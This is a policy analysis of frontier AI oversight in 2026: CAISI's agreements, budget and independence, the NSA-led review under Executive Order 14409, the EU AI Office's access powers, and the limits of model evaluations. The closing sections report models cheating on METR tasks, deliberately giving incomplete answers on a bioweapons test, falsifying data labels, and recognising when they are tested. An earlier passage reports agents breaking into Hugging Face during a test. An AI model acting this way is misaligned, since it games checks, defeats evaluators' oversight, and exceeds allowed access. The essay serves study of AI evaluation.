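On 5 May 2026 CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It had also renegotiated its two older agreements. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reports more than 40 completed evaluations, including some of unreleased models. Developers often supplied versions with weaker safeguards or none. The agreements allowed testing in classified settings, and specialists from other agencies could take part.

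The number of evaluations does not show how thorough they were. Transformer notes that the documents OpenAI and Anthropic published with GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable listed several weaknesses found by AISI and none found by CAISI. CAISI may have found weaknesses that the companies could not publish, but outsiders cannot check.

In April the White House removed the office's new director, Collin Burns, four days after he started. Transformer attributes this partly to the administration's hostility towards Anthropic, where he had worked. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July, and NIST's director, Arvind Raman, took over as acting head.

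CAISI also became less visible. In May the Commerce Department removed the details of the new agreements from its website without explanation. In June the administration told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments, though it could still do testing for the government's own use. Gizmodo's *White House defangs AI testing unit at the worst possible time*, citing the Wall Street Journal, names Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, as one of the officials who gave the instruction.

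In July, despite the halt, NIST published a joint assessment by CAISI and AISI of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot. The testers found that its safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive hacking. But Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on a House committee on China, complained in August that CAISI no longer published findings on propaganda in Chinese models, a subject it was specifically directed to study under the AI Action Plan.

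By October the office had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. "Super intelligence" is the president's preferred term for AI.

### Ten million dollars or fifteen

Published figures for CAISI's budget differ because some include a loan. Congress gave the office up to $10 million for the 2026 financial year. CAISI also had a $10 million loan from the federal Technology Modernization Fund, spread over 2025 and 2026. IFP adds half the loan to the $10 million from Congress to get about $15 million. The Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) gives only the $10 million. The loan period had ended by the time it appeared in November, so the lower figure was probably the better guide.

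The loan also explains most of the disagreement about how CAISI's budget compares with AISI's. At $1.25 to $1.35 to the pound, AISI's £66 million a year is worth $83 million to $89 million. This is eight or nine times $10 million, which fits the Associated Press's figure of one-eighth, and between five and a half and six times $15 million, which fits Transformer's "almost six times". The Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* puts CAISI's budget at roughly one-tenth of AISI's. That memo uses figures from mid-2025, before the year for which IFP gives $15 million, and its "one-tenth" seems to be loosely rounded.

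IFP also calculates that the United States would spend $850 million a year on AI evaluation if it spent the same share of its government budget as Britain does. This figure is a poor guide to what CAISI needs, because testing a given model costs about the same in a large country as in a small one.

### What an evaluation office pays for

Most of the $84 million that IFP recommends would go on staff. IFP assumes that each technical employee would cost about $350,000 a year, made up of a salary of $195,200 plus other employment costs. It adds 10 per cent to the staff total for overheads, then adds 10 per cent of that larger sum for outside contracts and 8 per cent for computing power. Applied to the $84 million, these assumptions imply about $65 million for staff and only about $6 million for computing power. The staff budget would pay for roughly 185 people, compared with the 20 to 30 CAISI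 has had.

Testing takes so many people because much of it is slow. Evaluators have to write the tasks and find the software setup in which each model performs best. They also have to read hundreds of pages of a model's reasoning to see whether it really solved a problem, or failed only because the question was faulty.

IFP hopes to save money later by moving staff from building tests to running them, because it expects a finished test to last for many years. AISI's experience suggests otherwise, because models completed its Zero Energy range much sooner than it had expected. If hacking tests become too easy this quickly, CAISI would have to keep paying people to build new ones, and $84 million might not be enough.

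The Federation of American Scientists has a more ambitious plan, called "CAISI+". The office would have 80 to 150 technical staff and a computing centre secure enough to resist a hostile state. In an emergency, its director could warn the president directly.

| Proposal | Cost per year | What it would pay for |
|---|---|---|
| AI Security and Innovation Act, a House bill | $20m | About the same work as now, with a basis in law |
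| IFP, limited version | $26m | Basic evaluations and standards |
| Administration's request for 2027 | $27m | Faster testing of frontier models and more work on Chinese ones |
| IFP, equipped version | $84m | All the AI readiness work in the AI Action Plan |
| Federation of American Scientists | $67m–155m, plus $155m–275m to set up | The above range of staff, a secure computing centre and an emergency role |

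The two think tanks' annual figures overlap, so they differ mainly on the setup cost, which depends on whether the government needs to hold a model's weights. A tester can learn a great deal by using a model on the developer's computers, but some tests require the weights themselves, and others use secrets, such as nuclear weapon designs, that the government would not want to send to a company. The Federation thinks 128 to 512 advanced chips would be enough to run these tests, a tiny number by commercial standards. The difficulty is protecting the weights, since a foreign government that stole a copy would have the whole model.

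Both organisations want Congress to spend more, and neither figure is a contractor's quote. Congress is also far from spending that much. A draft bill, the Great American AI Act, would authorise $100 million for CAISI, but House rules stopped lawmakers from adding a similar sum to the AI Security and Innovation Act because a committee had set a $20 million ceiling. Transformer doubts that money alone would solve CAISI's main problem, which is that nobody in government or at the developers has to listen to it.

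### How Executive Order 14409 works

Trump signed the order on 2 June 2026, a few weeks after refusing to sign an earlier version hours before the planned ceremony. According to Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA*, the earlier version would have given the government 90 days with a new model. Trump was worried about losing America's lead over China, and the final version allows up to 30 days.

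The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) is the text of the order. Its procedure for judging models has five steps:

1. The Treasury, the NSA and the agency that protects civilian government networks develop a classified benchmark of how well AI models can attack and defend computer systems. They consult NIST's director and several White House officials.
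2. They set a threshold on it. A model that reaches the threshold is a "covered frontier model".
3. The NSA's director makes the determination, after consulting other officials.
4. A developer may ask whether a model it is working on is covered. If so, it may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure.
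5. The developer and the government choose those partners together.

The 30 days come before the release to trusted partners, which may itself come before the public release. If the developer lets the government keep access, the government could therefore have a model for much more than 30 days before the public does.

The order does not mention CAISI by name. Some officials told the Wall Street Journal that the order assigned a new group work that CAISI was already doing. Transformer reports that CAISI would still play a "crucial" role in the framework, but the NSA makes the decision.

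Developers can refuse to hand over a model, and the order expressly rules out using it to create a licensing system. But they can't refuse the designation. Christopher Koopman, who runs the Abundance Institute, a think tank, objected to this, writing: "You can't decline the label." The order attaches no duties to the label, so his complaint matters most if customers or other officials treat a covered model differently.

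Thirty days should be enough to run existing tests, but not to build a new one for an unexpected ability. AISI needed five months to build Zero Energy.

### What the order leaves out

The benchmark covers only cyber capabilities. A model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was mediocre at hacking would fall below the threshold. The government can't test for such dangers under this order, but it can under CAISI's own agreements, which cover national security risks more broadly.

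The framework officials drew up from the order also excludes open models, whose weights anyone can download. Axios' *Scoop* (2026), citing several people who attended briefings, reports that it expressly avoids restricting these models after their release. A voluntary American process could do little about Chinese open models anyway. "This was never going to be the right tool for Kimi K3 or Qwen," the lobbyist Joseph Hoefer says in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), naming two of the best-known. CAISI can test such models without their developers' permission, as it did with Kimi K3, so its published assessments are more useful for these models than the new framework.

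Axios reported in September that the framework had no process for companies to tell the public about real-world incidents caused by unreleased models. In July, during a test, OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A review shortly before release would come too late to prevent such an accident.

The Congressional Research Service notes that agencies also have to carry out the order from their existing budgets. It warns that the review could miss dangerous models if developers declined to take part, if officials defined covered models too narrowly, or if the time allowed was too short.

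### What officials have confirmed

The order set a deadline of 1 August for both the classified benchmark and the voluntary framework. Two days after the deadline, a White House official told Axios that the framework "was complete by the deadline" but did not mention the benchmark (Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026)). Officials presented the framework to companies on 4 August but did not let them scan or photograph it.

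According to Axios's sources, the framework describes a covered model as a closed one with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks, but doesn't clearly define those abilities or risks. During the review, the model would stay in a high-security environment, with a log of everyone who used it. Officials from several agencies would take part, and they encouraged companies to submit models close to their final form. Testing a near-final model should make the results more relevant, since even two versions of Mythos Preview differed greatly in hacking ability, but it leaves the developer less time to fix anything the testers find.

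No model is publicly known to have received the designation. In early September Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said his company had submitted Astra for review and called the process "productive", according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. This is good evidence that the review was in use by then, but it does not show that the NSA had designated Astra, because a developer can also request a review to find out whether its model is covered. Neither the government nor the companies have to publish the results or say who took part. In August the NSA's deputy director said the agency wanted access to "all" models but did not name the participating companies, according to DiMolfetta (2026) in *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*.

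### Secret tests and secret rules

There is good reason to keep the test tasks secret, because a model that has memorised the answers to a hacking test may not be able to hack anything else. The Associated Press compares AI testing unfavourably with car safety, where government researchers publish their crash-test results. Crash tests, however, still work when carmakers know what to expect, because a car that protects the dummy will usually protect a driver too.

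Some results would also be dangerous to publish, since a report explaining how a model broke into a power company's network would help future attackers. Semafor's *View* argues that the review is mainly useful for giving the government a head start on new abilities, including offensive ones it would want to keep private. It also suggests that the government has little to hide yet, because nobody knows how to certify a model as safe.

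But an immature science is more likely to contain mistakes, so it has a greater need for outsiders to find them. The Navy's magnetic torpedo exploder was so secret that crews discovered its faults only in battle. If the NSA's benchmark contained a similar fault, such as a range that a configuration error made impossible to complete, developers and independent researchers would be most likely to notice. The order lets officials share assessments with them "as appropriate", but does not require it.

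A government can publish test results without revealing the test. AISI published Mythos Preview's scores, which let other people question them and businesses prepare, but it didn't explain how to repeat the attack. In June, Budd (2026), a Republican senator, praised the NSA's expertise but asked the White House to let CAISI publish where possible. He pointed out that CAISI's reports on security flaws in DeepSeek's models had helped businesses avoid unsafe products.

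De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, proposes that officials keep their test methods classified but publish the kinds of ability that trigger a review, the review's time limit and its outcome. Export controls have long worked this way. The government published the length of encryption key that brought a product under the rules, so developers could work out their obligations in advance, but it kept its assessment methods secret.

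AI has no measure as convenient as key length. The nearest equivalent is the computing power used in training, which De Mooy accepts is only a rough screen. A published threshold for hacking ability might also tempt a developer to make its model score just below it. The government could still publish how many models it reviewed, how long the reviews took and whether it asked for changes.

The case for secrecy is much weaker for the framework than for the benchmark, because the order does not classify the framework. The White House official told Axios that the lack of classification did not oblige the administration to "broadcast" it. Yet companies outside the process can't tell whether the rules apply to them, or how to become a trusted partner and get early access to the best models. De Mooy counts roughly 100 organisations with such access, chosen by unpublished criteria. *Washington is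 keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reports complaints from smaller developers and the fear that officials are quietly deciding who gets a head start.

### Research centres as outside checkers

In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it. She suggests that the Defense Department appoint federally funded research and development centres to check the standard. These centres, which include MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and parts of MITRE, do long-term research for the government. They already have secure buildings and computer security experience, so they could examine a classified benchmark without making it public. They also do not take money from AI developers. Government agencies would still make the final decision on each model.

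Liu also wants NIST to publish the criteria for trusted partners. She concedes that an extra assessor would take time and money, and the time matters because the whole review lasts 30 days. But the centres could check the benchmark between reviews, so the extra check need not delay each model's review.

The proposal would do more to protect the benchmark from developers than from the government. The centres depend on the Defense Department for much of their work, and the NSA is part of that department. When the CIA hired an outside contractor to test Iraq's aluminium tubes, the contractor's work made the agency more confident in the wrong answer. A centre would be a better check if it could choose its own tests and send its objections to Congress as well as to the NSA.

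### Moving CAISI closer to the White House

On 12 October The Information, a technology news site, reported that three senior CAISI officials would move to the White House and report to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, head of its science and technology office. CNA, which carried the story, adds that Lutnick had invited both men about six months earlier to help manage CAISI. A White House official attributed the move to poor coordination with the Commerce Department and a desire to have CAISI's leaders closer to where decisions were made. In November two former officials told the Associated Press that CAISI officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office. CAISI remained in the Commerce Department.

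Supporters of the move argue that CAISI had little influence where it was. Transformer describes the Fable 5 decision as the result of a contest between people the president listened to, who did not include CAISI's director. Testers are also easier to consult in a crisis if they work nearby rather than in another department. Some supporters also expect the move to bring more money. AISI still published results that embarrassed OpenAI after it moved to the Cabinet Office.

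Critics fear that officials would soften or suppress findings to suit the president or the industry. They have some evidence, since the White House had already removed one CAISI director and the administration had stopped the office's reports. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal research group, told the Associated Press that treating safety as a national security matter draws attention away from consumer protection, privacy and civil rights. Lori Trahan, a Democratic congresswoman, wants oversight placed in a civilian agency, "where it can be seen and questioned".

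However, both of those interventions happened while CAISI was still fully inside the Commerce Department, so distance from the White House had not protected it. The move may therefore reduce CAISI's independence less than critics suggest, because it had so little to begin with. A law that gave the director a fixed term and the office a right to publish would protect its staff better. The Federation of American Scientists' plan would give the director a direct line to the president but set out the role in law. The AI Security and Innovation Act would write CAISI's present duties into law and commission a study of whether to take it out of NIST. Some lawmakers have discussed moving CAISI to the Energy, State or Defense Department instead, because the Commerce Department's main job is to promote economic growth.

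Influence that depends on particular officials can also disappear quickly. The three CAISI officials had been due to report to Cairncross, but in November, little more than a month after that plan became public, the White House replaced him with Kirsten Davies, the Defense Department's chief information officer. *White House Replaces Cybersecurity Official After Tech Outages*, a Wall Street Journal report in the Hindustan Times, quotes an unnamed source as saying Trump supported the change because Cairncross lacked the credentials for the job. Davies has run computer security at large companies, so she may find it easier to judge CAISI's work.

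## The EU AI Office and its power to demand access

British and American officials test frontier models by agreement with the developers, but the European Union can demand access. Under the 2024 AI Act, the European Commission (the EU's executive) can require a developer to hand over documents, open a model to examiners or take it off the European market. The Commission's AI Office does most of this work. By early December 2026, the office was publicly known to have used only the mildest of these powers, the request for information.

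### What changed on 2 August 2026

The Act's rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025. Every developer must document its models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. Developers of models that pose "systemic risk", a risk of large-scale harm, must also test them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from attackers. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) gives cyber-attacks and loss of control as examples of systemic risk.

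For the first year the Office could not punish a developer that ignored these rules. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to investigate, demand access to models, order corrections and impose fines. *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Wilson Sonsini, puts the maximum fine at €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. A developer with a turnover of €20 billion could therefore be fined up to €600 million.

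The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out the detailed procedure. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*, the regulation took effect on 10 August, eight days after the powers it governs.

### One model's route through the law

Suppose a company trains a model with 200 billion weights on 15 trillion tokens of text. A common rule of thumb for the computation required is

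**C = 6 × N × D**

where *N* is the number of weights and *D* the number of tokens. This gives 1.8 × 10²⁵ operations. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵, so the company has two weeks to notify the Commission. It can argue that its model is an exception. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its abilities warrant it.

Suppose next that researchers find the model much better at attacking power networks than the company's documents suggest. The Act set up a scientific panel of independent experts, which can send the Office a "qualified alert" about a model it suspects of posing a concrete risk. Springlex's *Article 18 Procedure to issue qualified alerts* (2025) requires a simple majority of the members for an alert, so 31 of the panel's 60 experts would have to agree. The Office can then investigate but doesn't have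 to, and it can also investigate without an alert.

The AI Office would probably start with documents. The European Commission's *Article 91* lets it request the developer's documentation and any other information it needs to judge compliance. If the answers are insufficient, *Article 92* lets it evaluate the model. It can also evaluate a model to investigate a systemic risk, without first showing that the documents fell short. In either case it must consult the AI Board, which represents the member states, and it may appoint outside experts to do the testing.

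The examiners can ask for as much access as the company's own employees have, including the weights, the source code and the computers that host the model. The company must remove any restrictions that would seriously impede the test. The Commission can also make the company switch off its logs so that the company can't see what the examiners tried. AISI has persuaded developers to turn off their filters, but it can't require any of this.

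Under Article 93 of the AI Act, the European Commission can require a company to reduce a systemic risk if an evaluation of its model raises a "serious and substantiated concern" about that risk. The Commission can also restrict, withdraw or recall the model, and the text does not make this depend on an evaluation. Read literally, the law requires more evidence for ordering a fix, such as a better filter, than for taking the model off the market, although a court would probably expect good evidence for a recall too.

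| Step | What the Office receives | Who can read it | Time allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notification | Notice that the model has passed the threshold | Office staff | Two weeks |
| Qualified alert | The panel's reasons for suspecting a risk | Office staff, who inform the Board before acting | No limit |
| Request for information (Article 91) | The developer's documents and answers | Office staff, and the panel if it needs them for its work | Set in each request |
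| Evaluation (Article 92) | Use of the model, possibly with its weights and code | Office staff and appointed experts | A deadline for giving access, but none for finishing the tests |
| Corrective measures (Article 93) | The developer's commitments, which the Commission can make binding | Office staff | No limit |
| Fine (Article 101) | A written defence of up to 50 pages | Office staff; outside lawyers and experts for the developer can read most of the Commission's file | At least 21 days for the defence; five years from the conduct for the fine |

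Each formal step in the investigation restarts the five-year period, up to a total of ten years, excluding time in court. A full case could easily continue after the model is no longer in use.

In an emergency, the Commission can keep a model off the market before opening a case if it sees an urgent risk of serious damage and preliminary evidence that the developer has broken the Act. The EU wrote this rule for such emergencies, whereas American officials had to stretch export law to get Fable 5 taken offline. The rule would be harder to use against a developer that followed the Act but still released a dangerous model.

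This emergency power may also be open to challenge. CCIA Europe, a technology trade association, objected to the draft in April in its *Consultation Response to AI Office Consultation on Detailed Arrangements* (2026), arguing that an implementing regulation cannot create powers the law did not grant. It wanted the Commission to drop the power or at least require evidence of a "direct and immediate" risk. The Commission kept the power without that wording, so a developer could still make this argument in court.

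### The first requests

Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the first formal requests to 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. Mätzler's date is probably more reliable because his firm represents developers under the Act. The requests came weeks after a series of security incidents at leading AI companies, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*.

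The Office called each one a "Simple request for information", but under Article 91 the developer of a general-purpose model "shall supply" the information, and Article 101 allows a fine if it does not. For some other AI products, a company may ignore a simple request.

According to Mondaq, one set of requests went to developers of some of the most advanced models and covered security, outside evaluations and monitoring after release. The Commission did not name the recipients of these safety requests. The other set went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data or joined informal talks with the Office. Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) reports that the Commission was still reviewing replies on 11 October. It describes the 30 companies as answering questions about safety, but if Mondaq is right, most of them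 had to answer questions about copyright.

*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that by late November the Commission had sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions. It asked how many safety incidents they had had, where these had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since. It also asked about reports that new models were becoming harder to monitor. Three months after the first requests, the Commission had not announced an Article 92 evaluation, a corrective measure or a fine. AISI, by contrast, had received a stronger version of Mythos Preview within weeks of reporting on the first version.

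### Waiting for Mythos

When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026, the AI Office could not yet demand access to it. The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic* reports that the Commission held four or five meetings with Anthropic without getting access, while OpenAI volunteered its GPT-5.5 Cyber model. A Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, would not say whether the Commission had asked for Mythos. On 7 May he said it was "not a question of access", according to *ЕК усиливает давление на Anthropic из-за отсутствия доступа к ИИ Mythos* (2026) by the Azerbaijani news agency Report. The agency added that the Commission was signalling it could demand such models from August.

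By June, Anthropic had offered ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, access to Mythos. The two sides still had to agree on terms, including how much Anthropic could see of European systems, according to Mediafax's *Anthropic oferă UE acces la Mythos*. They also needed American approval. StartupCafe's *Anthropic va oferi Uniunii Europene acces la modelul avansat de inteligenţă artificială*, citing CNBC, says that the US government had at first opposed sharing the model with other governments.

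On 10 September Regnier confirmed that ENISA had access to Mythos 5, the successor model, and was testing it. The New Indian Express' *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (2026) adds that ENISA already had OpenAI's latest models, including GPT-6 Astra. Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, three months later* (2026) reports that selected partners had received Mythos 5 in June. No EU body is publicly known to have used Mythos Preview.

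ENISA is separate from the AI Office and has no powers under Article 92. Regnier credited ENISA's access to "constructive engagement" with Anthropic, so even after 2 August the EU seems to have relied on the company's cooperation to get the model it most wanted.

A demand might not have worked. The Act applies to models that a developer supplies in the EU, and Anthropic had given Mythos Preview mainly to American organisations, so it could have argued that the Act did not yet cover the model. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, says the rules cover a model's whole life cycle, but no court has ruled on how far that reaches. If the US government forbade a company to share a model that the EU demanded, a European fine would not remove the American ban, and the company might keep the model out of Europe.

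### Staff and contracts

*Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reports, citing a Commission official, that the Office had 145 staff in July, including 34 working on regulation and compliance and 38 on AI safety. The safety team was larger than all of CAISI but less than half the size of AISI's technical staff. The figures do not show how many people on the safety team could run a test.

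The Commission proposed 38 more posts for 2027, subject to the EU budget. Filling them all would bring the two teams to about 110 people. Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* (2026) reports that the Commission was already advertising contract jobs in both teams. These jobs follow the EU civil service pay scale, so the Office cannot raise its offer to a particular engineer to match a developer's. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a recommendation by the think tank Pour Demain for at least 160 supervisory staff by 2030. Pour Demain campaigns for stronger enforcement, so its figure is closer to a request than a neutral estimate.

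The Office also planned to buy expertise. In May 2025 it invited bids for technical help worth €9 million (MLex's *Contract for systemic risks under AI Act issued by EU Commission* (2025)), which is about what AISI spends in six weeks. Five of the six contracts cover particular dangers:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and accidents;
- cyber-attacks;
- loss of control;
- harmful manipulation;
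- wider risks to society, such as damage to democratic processes.

The European Commission's tender notice, *Artificial Intelligence Act*, says the contractors will help the Commission monitor compliance and assess risks. Bids were due in August 2025, a year before the Office could begin enforcement.

Finding independent evaluators may be harder than paying them. Before appointing an expert, the Commission must consider any contracts the expert has had with developers in at least the previous 12 months. The rule is sensible, but people learn to test frontier models largely by working with the companies that make them. The rule does not ban such experts, so the Commission will have to decide how much independence to give up for experience. It can also appoint members of the scientific panel directly, but they are advisers, and the panel first met only shortly before enforcement began.

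In September the Commission said it was building secure environments where it could test advanced models itself, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026). It had also appointed Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist who works on verifying and controlling AI systems, to advise on testing.

### The developers' own reports

Until those environments are ready, much of what the Office knows will come through the Code of Practice, a voluntary document that independent experts wrote to show developers how to comply with the Act. The EU published it in July 2025. Under its safety and security chapter, developers should document how they manage systemic risks and send the Office a report on each model, including the tests they ran. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral signed the whole code. Soares reports that X signed only the safety chapter and that Meta signed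 nothing. A company that doesn't sign must still obey the Act, but has to show compliance in another way.

These reports regularly give the Office information that it would otherwise have to request formally, but they describe tests that the developer chose, ran and interpreted. In an open letter to EU leaders that Uuk summarises, Pour Demain and other groups complained that the most demanding duties depend on developers' own declarations. They wanted the EU to be able to verify claims about computing power and test results.

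### Can legal power buy skill?

A regulator that can demand access may not need many testers of its own, because it can hire others to do the testing. Access may also attract recruits, as AISI hopes, and the AI Office could in principle let them examine much more of a model than AISI can. The Act also gives regulators information that a developer might prefer to keep quiet. For example, Euractiv has reported that OpenAI notified the EU under the Act after its agents broke into Hugging Face.

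There is little evidence so far that the Office's powers have helped it become skilled at testing. Its staff is growing, but no published evaluation shows what they can do. ENISA's access to Mythos 5 is also weak evidence that the powers work, because Anthropic had offered access two months before the powers took effect. The prospect of a formal demand may have encouraged the offer, but Anthropic also had European customers to consider.

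The Office's public record is much closer to the opposing view, that a regulator without in-house testers ends up reading developers' reports. The Act may encourage this, because the Office can evaluate a model for compliance only after finding the developer's information insufficient, and a report on a badly designed test can look complete. Newport's depth records made the Mark 14 torpedo look sound in the same way. Outside contractors could run a new test, but the Office would still need people who could tell whether it tested the right thing.

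The Office does not need an enormous staff for this. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a group that wants active enforcement, told Soares that the Office should focus on the few companies with the most capable models. She also thought the first three to six months would probably shape enforcement for years.

Political pressure may push the Office towards easier cases. After the Commission announced in July that it was fining Google €890 million under a different law, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and threatened that it would pay "a very big price". If the Commission expects that reaction to every fine, it has reason to prefer violations that are easy to prove. Anyone can check whether a developer has published a summary of its training data, but to show that a model is more dangerous than its developer claims, the Office would have to defend its own tests against the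 developer's experts, who know the model better.

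## Test results that no evaluator can read with confidence

The EU's AI Office can demand access to a model, but evaluators with access may still be unable to interpret the test results. In June 2026 the non-profit METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI gave it the final model, a version of it without the usual guardrails, and the model's unedited written reasoning. METR obtained three estimates of the model's ability from one set of runs, and the highest was more than 20 times the lowest.

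### What a time horizon measures

METR's main measure is the *50% time horizon*. This is the length of task, in human working time, that METR predicts a model will complete half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. For most tasks, METR pays skilled professionals to attempt them and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs the model six times on each task and fits a logistic curve:

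**p = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)ᵇ)**

Here *p* is the model's chance of success, *t* is the time a human expert needs, *h* is the time horizon, and *b* sets how quickly the chance falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the chance is one half. If *h* is two hours and *b* is 1, the model should complete 67 per cent of one-hour tasks and 33 per cent of four-hour tasks.

A two-hour horizon means that a model is expected to complete about half of the METR tasks that take a person two hours. Models usually finish much faster than people, so the horizon is not a measure of how long a model can work alone. The tasks are mostly in programming, machine learning and computer security, with clear instructions and automatic marking, so readers cannot conclude that the model can do half of all two-hour jobs. The human times are also those of a capable newcomer, who would be slower than somebody who already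 knew the project.

The estimate becomes very sensitive to small changes in the score when a model succeeds at almost everything. Suppose that *b* is 1 and every task takes 10 hours. A model that completes half of the tasks has a horizon of 10 hours. The horizon rises to 40 hours at 80 per cent, 90 hours at 90 per cent and 190 hours at 95 per cent, so changing the mark on one attempt in twenty can double the result.

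### Three estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol

METR (2026) found that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model it had tested with the same basic software. METR counts a model as cheating when it exploits a fault in the test or uses a method the task forbids. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. METR's estimate of Sol's time horizon depended on how it scored these attempts.

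| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5–40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13–11,400 hours |
| Count as success | over 270 hours | – |

Each rule for scoring attempts that involve cheating has a drawback. Counting them as failures may underrate the model, since it might also have been able to do the task honestly. Counting them as successes credits the model with work it did not do. Discarding them left METR with no results for several of the long tasks that reveal most about a strong model. The top of that interval, 11,400 hours, is more than five years of full-time work. METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement.

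An official could not even have used the estimates to tell whether Sol was the strongest model available. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* points out that 11.3 hours would put Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos. The other two estimates would put it far ahead of Opus 4.6.

Even if Sol had never cheated, METR would have struggled to measure it, because METR has too few long tasks. METR (2026) expanded its collection to 228 tasks in January, but only 31 would take a person eight hours or more. It had measured human times for five of those 31 and relied on estimates for the rest. It now warns that any horizon above 16 hours is unreliable. *How to game the METR plot*, an online critique, argues that a model can score much higher by getting a few of the longest tasks right, through luck or through training too closely on similar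 problems. Statistical choices also matter more for long horizons. In March METR (2026) reported that correcting a modelling mistake had cut recent models' horizons by up to 20 per cent and had affected earlier models less.

METR still judged that Sol was not far beyond its rivals in software and research, and could not fully automate AI research. It based this on the long-term trend and on other test scores, which OpenAI supplied. Both are weaker evidence than a direct measurement, because OpenAI had an interest in the outcome and a trend cannot be used to detect a model that departs from it. OpenAI also had to approve METR's post before publication, although METR says this did not change its conclusions.

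### Weak elicitation

Unlike cheating, which can make a model look more capable than it is, poor elicitation can make it look less capable. METR saw a small effect of this kind when it replaced its own testing software with a system built by AISI and ran five models on the same tasks in both. Only the software and prompts differed, but two of the models, GPT-4o and o3, did significantly better in the old system, where o3's horizon was 94 minutes, compared with 78 in the new one. The effect was not consistent, since o3 did about equally well in both systems on METR's newer set of tasks.

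Refusals can hide much more of what a model knows. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test of 60 multiple-choice questions about the obscure practical knowledge needed to make biological weapons. Astra scored 63 per cent, well below OpenAI's expert benchmark of 80 per cent. But it had refused many questions or deliberately given incomplete answers. When OpenAI counted all of those as correct, the score rose to 90 per cent. Astra's real knowledge lies somewhere between the two figures, so the test could not show whether it reached the benchmark.

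The best remedy is to test a version of the model that does not refuse, and to try several prompts and sets of tools on a small sample of tasks before the main test. But no tester can try every combination. OpenAI calls its own results a lower bound on what the model can do, because someone may later find a better way to use it.

### Easy and faulty tests

OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, claims that the model scored 98 per cent on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of advanced mathematics problems, and 100 per cent on the hacking test ExploitBench. A model that gets full marks may be slightly or vastly better than the test requires. The test also cannot distinguish it from a stronger successor.

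Faulty tasks distort scores in both directions. When METR revised its collection in January, it removed 15 of its 170 tasks and changed the definitions of 40 others, generally because the instructions were confusing, the marking was wrong or cheating was too easy. It also added 73 tasks, then recalculated the horizons of 14 models. GPT-5's horizon rose by 55 per cent, from 138 minutes to 214, while the horizon of a 2023 version of GPT-4 fell by 57 per cent, from 8.5 minutes to 3.6. METR attributes such changes mainly to the new mix of tasks and to chance.

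Testers can write longer tasks and have people check them, but this is slow and expensive. METR would have to pay for about 14,400 hours of skilled work to time three experts on each of 30 month-long tasks. Within a few months, a new model might complete them all, as happened with AISI's hardest cyber range.

### Models that recognise a test

A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in ordinary use. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, had three days to test a near-final version of Astra in six simulated situations where it could deceive people or sabotage work. When Astra was set to reason at length, its written reasoning showed suspicion of a test in 41.1 per cent of samples, compared with 27.7 per cent for GPT-5.5 at the same setting. Astra's figure rose to 50.6 per cent at the maximum reasoning setting.

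In one of Apollo's tests, the model had to label data for a research project. GPT-5.6 Sol falsified labels in 36 of 100 runs, and Astra did so in 17 of 10,000. Apollo warned that Astra's low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about the model in either direction, because it so often recognised that it was being tested.

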